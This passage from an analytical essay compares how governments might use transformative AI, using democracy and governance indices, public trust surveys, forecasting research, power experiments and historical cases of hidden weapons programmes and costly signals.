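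Neither side offered much protection to people outside the United States. Anthropic's limit on surveillance covered people in the United States, and the company supported using Claude for lawful intelligence work abroad.

### The governments side by side

The table leaves out pauses that companies chose for themselves. "Unknown" means that too little reliable evidence is public to judge.

| Government | Careful | Inclusive | Humane | Where its position may explain its conduct |
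|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Mostly voluntary; it suspended two models briefly | Weak. It limits chips and rejected a UN science panel | Mixed. It punished a company that asked for limits, but courts can intervene. Effect of AI targeting on civilians unknown | It is ahead, so it gains by restricting chips and loses by slowing down |
| California, New York and Illinois | Binding rules on disclosure, with audits in Illinois | Little effect on foreigners | Unknown | California is home to many leading companies, so its rules reach them directly |
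| China | Compulsory tests, mainly of political content. Government tests for loss of control unknown | Mixed. Some workers have protection, but critics have no say | Very poor in Xinjiang. Present use there and in the military largely unknown | It is behind, so it gains by sharing models. It restricts minerals where it is ahead |
| European Union | Strong powers that are too new to judge; it delayed other rules | Many countries share decisions. Benefit to poorer countries unknown | Limits on police use, but its AI law leaves out the military | It has few leading companies to burden, but fears falling further behind |
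| Britain | Expert testing without power to stop a release | It refused the Paris declaration | Growing police use of face scanning. Military use largely unknown | It depends on American companies' cooperation |
| India | Unknown | It rents chips cheaply to its own researchers | Unknown | It is outside the race and gains from wider access |
| Israel | Unknown | Unknown | Poor by its own officers' accounts of Gaza, which the army disputes | Its enemy in Gaza could not match its technology |

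## Indices and surveys that compare governments

Several organisations publish scores for how democratic, competent or humane governments are, and newer indices rate how they govern AI. The scores make it easier to check a judgement about a government, because their makers ask the same questions about every country. But nobody designed them to predict how a government would use transformative AI. Anyone who uses them to rank governments must decide which scores to use for each standard and how much each should count.

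### How V-Dem turns opinions into numbers

The V-Dem Institute, which recorded the steep fall in American democracy in 2025, is based at the University of Gothenburg and depends largely on Swedish and European research funding. It asks more than 4,200 scholars and other experts questions such as how heavily a government censors the press. At least five experts typically rate each item, so that no single person decides a country's score.

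Experts differ in how strict they are, and one may call censorship "severe" where another calls it "limited". V-Dem's statistical model assumes that each expert sees the true level with some error and then picks a category using personal cut-off points. An expert chooses category k if

c(k) < z + e < c(k+1),

where z is the true level, e is the expert's error and the c's are that expert's cut-offs. The model can estimate the cut-offs because some experts rate several countries, and many rate the same invented ones. If one expert rates an invented country lower than everyone else does, the model treats that person as strict and adjusts for it. It also gives less weight to experts whose ratings fit poorly with the others'.

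V-Dem then combines the results. If E is the score for elections and C the score for legal rights and checks on the executive, the liberal democracy score is

0.25E¹·⁵⁸⁵ + 0.25C + 0.5 × E¹·⁵⁸⁵ × C.

The last term in the formula raises the scores of countries that do well on both C and E. Singapore scores 0.77 on C, slightly above America's 0.75, but only 0.43 on E, compared with America's 0.74. The formula gives Singapore 0.36 overall and America 0.57.

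These numbers are less exact than they look. V-Dem estimates about a two-in-three chance that the true American score is between 0.51 and 0.62. The countries ranked 42nd to 63rd all score within that range, so America's rank of 51st could easily be off by ten places in either direction.

V-Dem's scores bear on humane use because they partly reflect freedom from torture and political killing. They also bear on whether citizens have a say, but they hardly cover what a government does to foreigners.

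### Competence, cruelty and help for poor countries

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators mostly measure state capacity. They combine 35 sources, including surveys of households and firms and expert ratings, into scores for six subjects, such as corruption and government effectiveness. The World Bank's *Rule of Law* (2025), for example, gives each economy a score from 0 to 100. Before the 2025 revision, the Bank set the world average to zero every year, so the scores could not show whether the world as a whole was improving.

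The Bank's model gives more weight to sources that agree with the rest. This is sensible if their errors are independent, but sources may agree because their raters read the same newspapers. Kaufmann and Kraay (2024), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, analysed the effect of such shared errors.

The governments that the World Bank rates also own it. In 2021 an outside investigation found that staff had altered data in a different Bank index, *Doing Business*, to improve China's rank after pressure from the Bank's leadership. The Bank stopped publishing that index.

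The most direct measure for judging humane use is probably the human rights score that the political scientist Christopher Fariss introduced in 2014. It covers torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment, and draws heavily on the yearly reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. Fariss argued that these monitors had become stricter over time, so a government that had become less abusive might still get the same rating. He adjusted for this by relying partly on records of mass killing, which he considered more consistent, and the resulting scores show human rights improving since about 1980. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov (2018) replied that the improvement depends largely on how the model treats those records.

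The US government pays for one of the score's main sources. The State Department doesn't report on the United States itself, and in 2025 it made its reports on other countries much shorter. Future scores may therefore be based on less evidence.

These measures cover little about how governments treat foreigners. The Center for Global Development's *Commitment to Development Index 2025* (2025) ranks 38 countries on policies that affect poorer ones, using more than 40 indicators in eight areas: development finance, investment, migration, trade, environment, health, security and technology. Britain ranks fifth overall. The United States ranks 28th overall, tenth on trade and 36th on environment. The governments of Australia, Canada, Germany, Luxembourg and Sweden have helped fund the think tank's work in this field. All five countries are ranked, and Sweden and Germany take the top two places.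 These funding ties are a reason to check the method, though the center says its authors alone decide it.

The index cannot meaningfully compare the harm that different wars do to other countries, so the center left out Russia and Israel, which were both fighting major wars. The index counts arms exports and peacekeeping, but a government that mostly gives aid and occasionally invades another country could still rank well. The results also predate most of the aid cuts that America, Britain, France and Germany announced around 2025.

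### Indices made for AI

The Global Index on Responsible AI rates how governments protect people's rights as AI spreads. Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people* reports that the Global Centre on AI Governance, a South African organisation, produces the index, and that the second edition, in July 2026, compared 135 countries. IDRC's *Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections* reports that the first edition was funded by USAID, the former American aid agency, and two Canadian government bodies, one of which was IDRC.

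An index like this can easily reward governments for publishing documents, so its makers also looked for signs that governments had done what the documents promised. They found such evidence in only 55% of the cases where a policy was in force, according to the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. The average score was about 35 out of 100. Governments in poorer countries covered 4.7 of the index's topics on average, up from 2.5 in the first edition, but still had few binding protections. Governments in richer countries covered 11.1 topics on average.

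Chinese researchers lead the AGILE Index. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) published *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* through several Beijing institutes, one of which belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body. According to the online summary *Zeng et al. 2025 — AGILE Index 2025*, the index covers 40 countries and uses 43 indicators. Its guiding principle is that a country's governance of AI should match its level of AI development. One of its four groups of indicators measures AI development itself, which raises the scores of America and China.

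The first edition of AGILE gave the United States just over 70 points out of 100 and China 68.5, according to *China emerges as leader in AI development and governance*, which relies on a report in the state newspaper China Daily. A separate Chinese index gave the same order in July 2026, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). Both indices put the United States first, so neither simply favours China. V-Dem, however, ranks China 171st of 179 countries for democracy. These results are compatible because a country can have many AI laws and laboratories even if its citizens cannot remove the government.

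### Ranking six governments

The following example ranks the United States, China, Britain, Denmark, Singapore and India. It uses one measure for each standard:

- For careful use, V-Dem's deliberative score, which reflects whether leaders give public reasons, consult widely and take opposing arguments seriously.
- For inclusive use, the Commitment to Development Index.
- For humane use, V-Dem's score for legal rights and checks on the executive. Fariss's score would be closer to the standard, but V-Dem has figures for all six countries in 2025.

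V-Dem's scores, which Nord and colleagues list in its 2026 report, already run from 0 to 1. The development index ranks countries from 1 to 38, and the formula (38 − rank)/37 converts those ranks to scores from 1 for the best country to 0 for the worst. Britain, in fifth place, gets 33/37, or 0.89. This treats each step in the ranking as equally large, although some consecutively ranked countries may be almost level and others far apart.

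| Country | Careful | Development rank | Inclusive | Humane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.96 | 14 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Britain | 0.86 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Singapore | 0.75 | Not covered | Missing | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.61 | 28 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| India | 0.57 | 36 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| China | 0.23 | 34 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

One person might count the standards equally. Another might count carefulness twice, because a careless government could cause a disaster that nobody can undo.

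| Country | Equal weights | Carefulness counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | (0.96 + 0.65 + 0.98)/3 = 0.86 | (1.92 + 0.65 + 0.98)/4 = 0.89 |
| Britain | (0.86 + 0.89 + 0.90)/3 = 0.88 | (1.72 + 0.89 + 0.90)/4 = 0.88 |
| United States | (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.75)/3 = 0.54 | (1.22 + 0.27 + 0.75)/4 = 0.56 |
| India | (0.57 + 0.05 + 0.58)/3 = 0.40 | (1.14 + 0.05 + 0.58)/4 = 0.44 |
| China | (0.23 + 0.11 + 0.14)/3 = 0.16 | (0.46 + 0.11 + 0.14)/4 = 0.18 |

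Britain comes first with equal weights, and Denmark overtakes it when carefulness counts twice. Neither result means much, because the gap between the two countries with equal weights is 0.02, while the uncertainty in V-Dem's ratings alone is about 0.03. The United States, India and China stay in the same order either way.

Singapore's place depends on how its missing development score is handled. Averaging its other two scores gives 0.76 under both weightings, which puts it third. Counting the missing score as zero gives 0.51 with equal weights, just behind the United States, and 0.57 with carefulness counted twice, just ahead of it. Both methods assume something about how Singapore treats poorer countries that nobody has measured. With equal weights, Singapore would rank above the United States unless its development rank were about 34th or worse. It is more honest to leave the score blank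 and report this threshold.

Using a different version of the same index can also change the result. The Center for Global Development publishes a second ranking that takes account of how rich each country is. The United States is last of the 38 countries on that ranking, China is 33rd and India 30th. Using this ranking and equal weights, India and the United States have nearly the same overall score, at about 0.45 or 0.46 each. China scores higher than the United States on inclusiveness, but it would score higher overall only if inclusiveness made up about 79% of the total.

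The choice of measure matters even more than the weights. A Chinese official might object that V-Dem's deliberative score rewards public argument, while the party consults experts in private. If we measured carefulness with the first AGILE scores instead, America would get about 0.70 and China 0.685. With equal weights and the original development ranks, China's total would almost double, from 0.16 to 0.31, and America's would be 0.57.

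America therefore stays ahead of China in each of these versions unless inclusiveness gets most of the weight. But they all measure how governments behave without a decisive lead, not whether a government would hold back a powerful system it wanted.

### Whether the experts are too gloomy

V-Dem's scores make up two of the three columns in this ranking, so it matters whether its experts are biased. One objective measure of democracy is how often rulers lose elections, which should have become less common if rulers worldwide had been rigging the system more. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2023) found little sign of decline in such measures over the previous decade, and considered whether the experts had become too pessimistic.

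They also considered whether rulers had switched to subtler methods that the objective measures miss. They could not rule out a major decline of this kind, but said the existing evidence did not justify claiming that one had happened.

A shift to subtler methods is plausible because cheating can offset a fall in rulers' popularity, leaving their share of defeats unchanged. Suppose rulers used to lose 30% of elections, all of them fair. If they became less popular, they might lose 45% of fair elections, but they could bring the figure back down to 30% by pressuring newspapers and judges, which would make elections much less fair.

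V-Dem's researchers replied that they had tested for growing pessimism among their experts and found none. They also argued that supposedly objective measures depend on hidden judgements. To count jailed journalists, for example, someone has to decide who is a journalist and whether the government jailed them for their work.

*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* compared scholars who answered surveys on American democracy by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists. Those who had also rated countries for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than the others, which is reassuring about how V-Dem chooses its experts. But the article could not test Little and Meng's idea directly, and comparing scholars with one another would not reveal pessimism that most of them shared.

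The disagreement is partly about what democracy is. *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* describes Little and Meng's starting point as a "quasi-minimalist" idea of democracy, which gives great weight to whether elections replace governments. Measuring democracy takes more judgement if independent courts matter as much. Little and Meng replied to critics in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, saying they had wanted to start a debate about measurement, not to settle how democracy had changed.

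Their criticism weakens comparisons between countries less than it weakens trends. If experts everywhere became more pessimistic, every country's score would fall and the order would stay roughly the same. A bias against one country would be more serious, but it would have to be large to change the order. Raising both of America's V-Dem scores by 0.1 would lift its equally weighted total from 0.54 to 0.61, still between Britain and India. Switching to Freedom House, another well-known index, would not avoid the problem, since the Pew Research Center notes that it also relies on experts.

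### Whom the public trusts with AI

Public opinion is another way to compare governments. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025. It also ran two surveys in the United States, of 3,605 and 5,023 people, according to IT-Online. Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) gives the results as medians, so half of the countries had a higher figure and half a lower one.

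| Trust to regulate AI effectively | Trust | Do not trust |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Even in the 16 surveyed countries outside the European Union, a median of 48% trusted the EU, well above the American figure for all 25 countries. Pew did not survey people in China, and most of the countries it chose are democracies. A survey with more African, Arab and Central Asian countries might have shown more trust in China. Younger adults trusted China more than older adults did in 19 countries.

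People trusted their own governments slightly more than any of these three. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a median of 55%, with the highest trust in India and the lowest in Greece. V-Dem's experts rate Greece far above India for liberal democracy, so trust surveys and expert ratings measure different things.

The Democracy Perception Index measures, more broadly, whether people see a country positively or negatively. The polling company Nira Data runs the survey with the Alliance of Democracies Foundation, a Danish organisation that promotes democracy. *Global perceptions of US fall below Russia under Trump, survey finds* (Calero, 2026) reports that the latest edition questioned more than 94,000 people in 98 countries between 19 March and 21 April 2026. The figures for individual countries come from 46,600 of those people, in 85 countries.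 On a scale from −100% to +100%, the United States scored −16%, down from +22% two years earlier. Russia scored −11% and China +7%.

The *Democracy Perception Index 2025* (Nira Data and the Alliance of Democracies Foundation, 2025), a survey of more than 110,000 people, found for the first time that more countries had a positive view of China than of the United States. At about the same time, Pew's respondents trusted the United States more than China to regulate AI. The contrast may partly reflect the surveys' different countries and questions, but a person could also like China's foreign policy and still doubt that it would regulate AI well.

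These surveys are good evidence of legitimacy, meaning whether the people a government affects accept its authority. A government with a decisive lead in AI would make decisions for people everywhere, and neither America nor China has the trust of most people in a typical country that Pew surveyed. Inclusive use requires giving these people a say, so their distrust matters even if it is mistaken. It could also have practical effects. For example, other countries might accept AI rules more readily if the European Union helped to enforce them.

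Trust is much weaker evidence of how a government will behave. Few people know what their own government does about AI, let alone a foreign one, and many probably answer from a general impression of the country or its leader. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the same government to regulate AI.

Opinions can also change much faster than institutions. America's perception score fell by 38 points in two years, and the 2026 survey began less than three weeks after the United States started bombing Iran. People had good reason to think worse of its current leaders. But the next president might behave differently, and the survey does not measure whether American courts and elections would restrain a president who had transformative AI.

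## How far past conduct predicts conduct under new power

Histories, indices and surveys describe governments that do not have transformative AI. Anyone who uses them to choose between governments assumes that one with a good record would keep behaving well after it gained far more power. But it might have different leaders by then, or the power might change how its leaders behave, and the record may leave out what the government hid.

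### How well experts predict politics

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years testing how well experts predict political and economic events. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that the experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

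Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts Tetlock studied did worse than simple rules that assumed the recent past would continue. Experts who combined many ideas and readily changed their minds ("foxes") did better than those who explained everything with one big idea ("hedgehogs"). Someone who judges governments only by whether they hold elections, or who thinks that all great powers behave alike, is reasoning like a hedgehog.

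The success of simple rules for predicting conduct is a good reason to start with a government's record. But these rules work only while conditions stay much the same, and a decisive lead in AI would change those conditions.

Tetlock rejects the common claim that his work showed experts predict no better than chimps throwing darts. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. The forecasters estimated which countries would openly become nuclear powers and, in 1997, which borders would change. Nuclear status and borders both change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance.

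The researchers scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists did better than other forecasters, averaging 0.034 against 0.057. On borders, specialists had no advantage, averaging 0.097 against 0.092, and both groups' errors grew about two and a half times faster than on nuclear weapons as the forecasts looked further ahead. The samples were very small, with four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997.

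Later tournaments covered much shorter periods. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes one that IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, held from 2011 to 2015. A team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won it, but most questions were about events between a month and a year away. Skill at forecasting months ahead does not show that anyone can foresee how a government will behave decades from now. If transformative AI arrives within a year or two, today's leaders and institutions are a much better guide to that behaviour than if it arrives in 2060.

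### How much depends on the leader

A leader's effect on economic growth is hard to measure, because leaders often lose power when the economy is doing badly. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. The economy had not caused these deaths, so an unusual change in growth afterwards was probably due to the change of leader.

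They compared economic growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another raised growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The effect was about 2.1 points in autocracies, and they detected none in democracies. In their data, China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year after his death. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and then grew by 2.4% a year.

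After a leader died, the average change in growth was close to zero, and neither his age nor his time in office predicted the change. So a new leader can make a large difference, but it is hard to predict whether things will get better or worse.

Among autocracies, Jones and Olken found that a change of leader had strong effects in those without political parties and no effect in those with them. This might suggest that a change of leader would matter less in China than in a country under one man's personal rule, although Mao also ruled through a party and his death was one of the most dramatic cases in their study.

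Easterly and Pennings (2020) found that autocrats were no more likely than elected leaders to have a statistically significant effect on growth. They also called average growth during a leader's time in office "largely useless" for measuring what the leader contributed. But *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) used another method and again found that political leaders have effects, particularly outside democracies.

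Growth is also a poor measure of restraint. Jones and Olken found no unusual changes in wars after leaders died, though wars are so rare that they could easily have missed an effect. A government's record under one autocrat may still reveal little about its conduct under the next, because fewer people can stop the new ruler from changing course than in a democracy. The steep fall in America's democracy scores in 2025 suggests that a new president can greatly change a government's conduct too.

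### China under Mao, Deng and Xi

The same party has ruled China since 1949, but its conduct has varied widely. After the famine of the Great Leap Forward, Mao started the Cultural Revolution in 1966. Students, soldiers and officials persecuted supposed enemies of the revolution, and perhaps a million or more people died.

Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, was in charge by the end of 1978. He let markets grow, and in 1981 the party officially blamed Mao for the Cultural Revolution. Deng wanted leaders to share power and retire, and he preferred China to keep a low profile abroad. In 1989 he sent the army against protesters in Beijing, and soldiers killed hundreds of people at least.

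Xi Jinping, who took over in 2012, kept much of the market economy but reversed Deng's approach to leadership by concentrating power in himself and removing the limit on presidential terms. His government detained Uyghurs on a huge scale. China became more assertive abroad, for instance by building artificial islands in waters that its neighbours claim.

China's record has been a good guide to whether the Communist Party would keep its power but a poor one to how it would use it. A forecaster in 1976 who judged China by Mao's record would have missed the turn to markets, and one in 2005 might have wrongly expected leaders to keep retiring after ten years. Both would have been right to expect the party to tolerate no opposition.

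If a careful government has a 2% chance each year of becoming careless, the chance that it does so within 25 years is about 40% (1 − 0.98²⁵). Tetlock and colleagues point out that people tend to underestimate how quickly such risks accumulate.

### Whether power changes people

A government could also behave differently once it had more power, even with the same leaders. The best experiments on this give people real power over other people's money. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues studied 478 students at a Swiss university and randomly chose 162 of them to be leaders. Each leader had either one or three followers and decided how much everyone in the group, including the leader, would earn. Selfish choices gave the leader five points for every six the followers lost.

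About 39% of leaders with one follower and three options chose selfishly. With three followers and a fourth, even more profitable option, 78% did.

In a second experiment, students first said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% recommended a selfish choice. The researchers then gave some leaders more followers and later the extra option. Among leaders who had not recommended a selfish choice, 47% of those with little power never made one in these later rounds, compared with 19% of those with more power. Leaders who scored higher on a test of honesty behaved better at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. If governments are similar, a good record may predict how a government starts out but not how it changes.

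The experiment may show that people give in to larger temptations, rather than that power changes their character. The fourth option paid much more, and each follower lost less when three shared the same loss. The distinction hardly matters for predicting governments, because a decisive lead would offer enormous gains and could spread the harm over billions of people whom the leaders would never meet.

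*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) used the same design with 177 new leaders. As before, having more options made leaders act more selfishly. Having more followers made their moral reasoning less principled, but there was only suggestive evidence that this made them more selfish.

Experiments that merely make people feel powerful are much less reliable. In 2006 the psychologist Adam Galinsky and his colleagues reported that power made people worse at seeing things from others' point of view. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* lists one attempt to repeat this work, by the large project Many Labs 3, which found no evidence of the effect. *Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”*, which used 295 people instead of the original 113, failed to reproduce one of the two main effects and found a much weaker version of the other.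 *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* concluded that feeling powerful may do little or nothing for physical skills, though earlier experiments had found that it made people much better at golf and darts.

Defenders of this research have offered an explanation for some of the failures. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of retrieval moderates the effects of power*, found that asking people to remember having power can work less well, or even backfire, depending on how easily they recall it. That may be right, but such a fragile effect is a poor basis for predicting what a president would do.

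The experiments with real money deserve more weight, although they involved students, small sums and about an hour of power. They give a reason to expect conduct to worsen somewhat under new power, but no way to estimate how much worse a particular government would become.

### What outsiders cannot see

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons. Soon afterwards it began to expand its secret work on them, partly through Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories whose stated purpose was to make medicines. At its peak the programme employed tens of thousands of people. It prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

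In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. Britain learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

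Anyone who had judged the Soviet Union by its signing of the Biological Weapons Convention and its work against smallpox would have been badly wrong about whether it would give up biological weapons. The treaty had no inspectors, so a government that intended to cheat lost little by signing it.

Outsiders can also fail to recognise honesty. President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, who helped to run the Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating until he visited their sites in 1991.

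Open societies keep secrets too. In March 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. He said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Three months later, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the agency had been collecting their phone records for years. A free press helped Americans find out, but only after an insider broke the law. An AI project with very few human employees would have fewer people who could leak its secrets.

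### How much evidence should change a judgement

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move someone's opinion. Suppose a person starts with a probability p that a government is careful. The government then does something that a share a of careful governments and a share b of careless ones would do. The new probability is

ap / [ap + b(1 − p)].

If p is 50%, the answer depends only on the ratio of a to b. A promise is weak evidence if most careless governments would also make it. An action is much stronger evidence if a government with bad intentions would have to give up too much to imitate it. The following shares are invented.

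| What the government does | Careful governments that would do this | Careless governments that would do this | New estimate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a promise | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Does not make the promise | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| Sends a costly signal | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| Does not send the costly signal | 50% | 90% | 36% |

Only half of careful governments would send the costly signal, so its absence does not prove that a government is careless. But sending it is stronger evidence of care than making five promises, even if each promise counted as independent evidence. Promises are seldom independent, because a government willing to make one insincere promise will usually make others.

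In September 2015, for example, Xi said in Washington that China did not intend to militarise the islands it was building in the South China Sea. Within about three years, China had reportedly put missiles on some of them. A government that meant to keep the islands peaceful would have said the same thing.

A credible signal of care has to be harder for careless governments to send than for careful ones. A rich government could spend $10 billion on an AI safety laboratory and then ignore its findings, so the spending alone would be weak evidence of care.

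The table's estimates also describe the government as it is now. Suppose that 70% of governments that are careful today would stay careful with a decisive lead, and that 10% of careless ones would become careful. Someone with no evidence would then put the chance of careful use at 40%. The promise would raise this to 44%. The costly signal would raise it from 40% to 60%, a gain of 20 points instead of 33.

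### Acts that are hard to fake

A government with something to hide has the most to lose by admitting inspectors. But inspectors can judge only what they see. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles and let American inspectors live beside one of its missile factories. It was honest about most of those missiles but lied about its biological weapons at the same time. Similarly, a government could open its known data centres and train a dangerous system elsewhere, or show inspectors a less dangerous version. Cheating would be harder if inspectors chose the sites, arrived at short notice and could question staff in private.

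Giving up a usable advantage is also evidence of a government's intentions. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised to cut his armed forces by half a million troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe. The withdrawals that followed were good evidence that he did not plan to invade Western Europe, because he would have needed those tanks. But his government was also short of money, so his restraint was not purely a sign of good intentions.

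A government can fake such a sacrifice by giving up something it can't use or can easily replace. America's failure to attack the Soviet Union in 1947 is weak evidence because the attack would probably have gone badly. A government could also announce that it had deleted a dangerous AI model and secretly keep a copy. A government would be more convincing if it handed over scarce chips, or delayed a system that was ready and that rivals did not yet have.

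A government that publishes its own failures gives its critics evidence to use against it. Such an admission is weaker evidence of candour if outsiders have already found the problem. The Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl nuclear accident only after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation, when it could hardly deny it. A careless government could also publish small faults to seem candid and hide the serious ones. One check is whether later leaks or court cases reveal anything worse. Outsiders also need to avoid punishing candour, since a government that reports 20 accidents may be safer than one that reports none.

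The last useful act is to bind successors, which would help because leaders change. In 1984 China signed a treaty with Britain that promised Hong Kong its own system for 50 years from 1997. In 2020, less than halfway through, Beijing imposed a security law under which the authorities jailed many opposition politicians. Nobody outside China could enforce the treaty. America's promises can be fragile too. In 2018 President Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran that his predecessor had made.

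A ruler can fake this kind of commitment by including an easy way out or by controlling the court that interprets it. The commitment is stronger if other people hold something that a successor can't easily take back, such as part of the key to an encrypted model. The content of the commitment also matters, since China's constitution already binds future leaders to the party's rule, which does nothing to make them more humane.

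By these tests, the White House accord of September 2026 is closer to a promise than to a costly signal from the government, because it binds only the companies.

### Choosing when the evidence is weak

Comparing governments is useful even if nobody can know how one would use transformative AI, because officials still have to decide whether to sell chips to another country, and engineers still have to decide where to work. If they refuse to compare governments, they will make these choices out of habit or self-interest.

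Weak evidence should usually lead to modest action. Suppose exactly one of two governments would be careful, and someone thinks there is a 57% chance that it is country A. If the gain from helping the right country equals the loss from helping the wrong one, the expected benefit of helping A is 57% minus 43%, or about one-seventh of what it would be under certainty. At 83%, it is about two-thirds.

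So someone 57% confident in A should favour A if that requires giving up almost nothing, but should accept far less danger to support A than someone who was sure. Karnofsky's warning on Cold Takes that people are overconfident about who the "good guys" are supports this caution. Someone who treats 57% as 95% will accept more than six times as much risk as the evidence justifies.

Uncertainty is also a reason to prefer reversible choices. A country can sell another a limited number of chips, watch whether it admits inspectors and reports accidents, and then sell more or stop. The seller could not take back help that had already given the other country a decisive lead.
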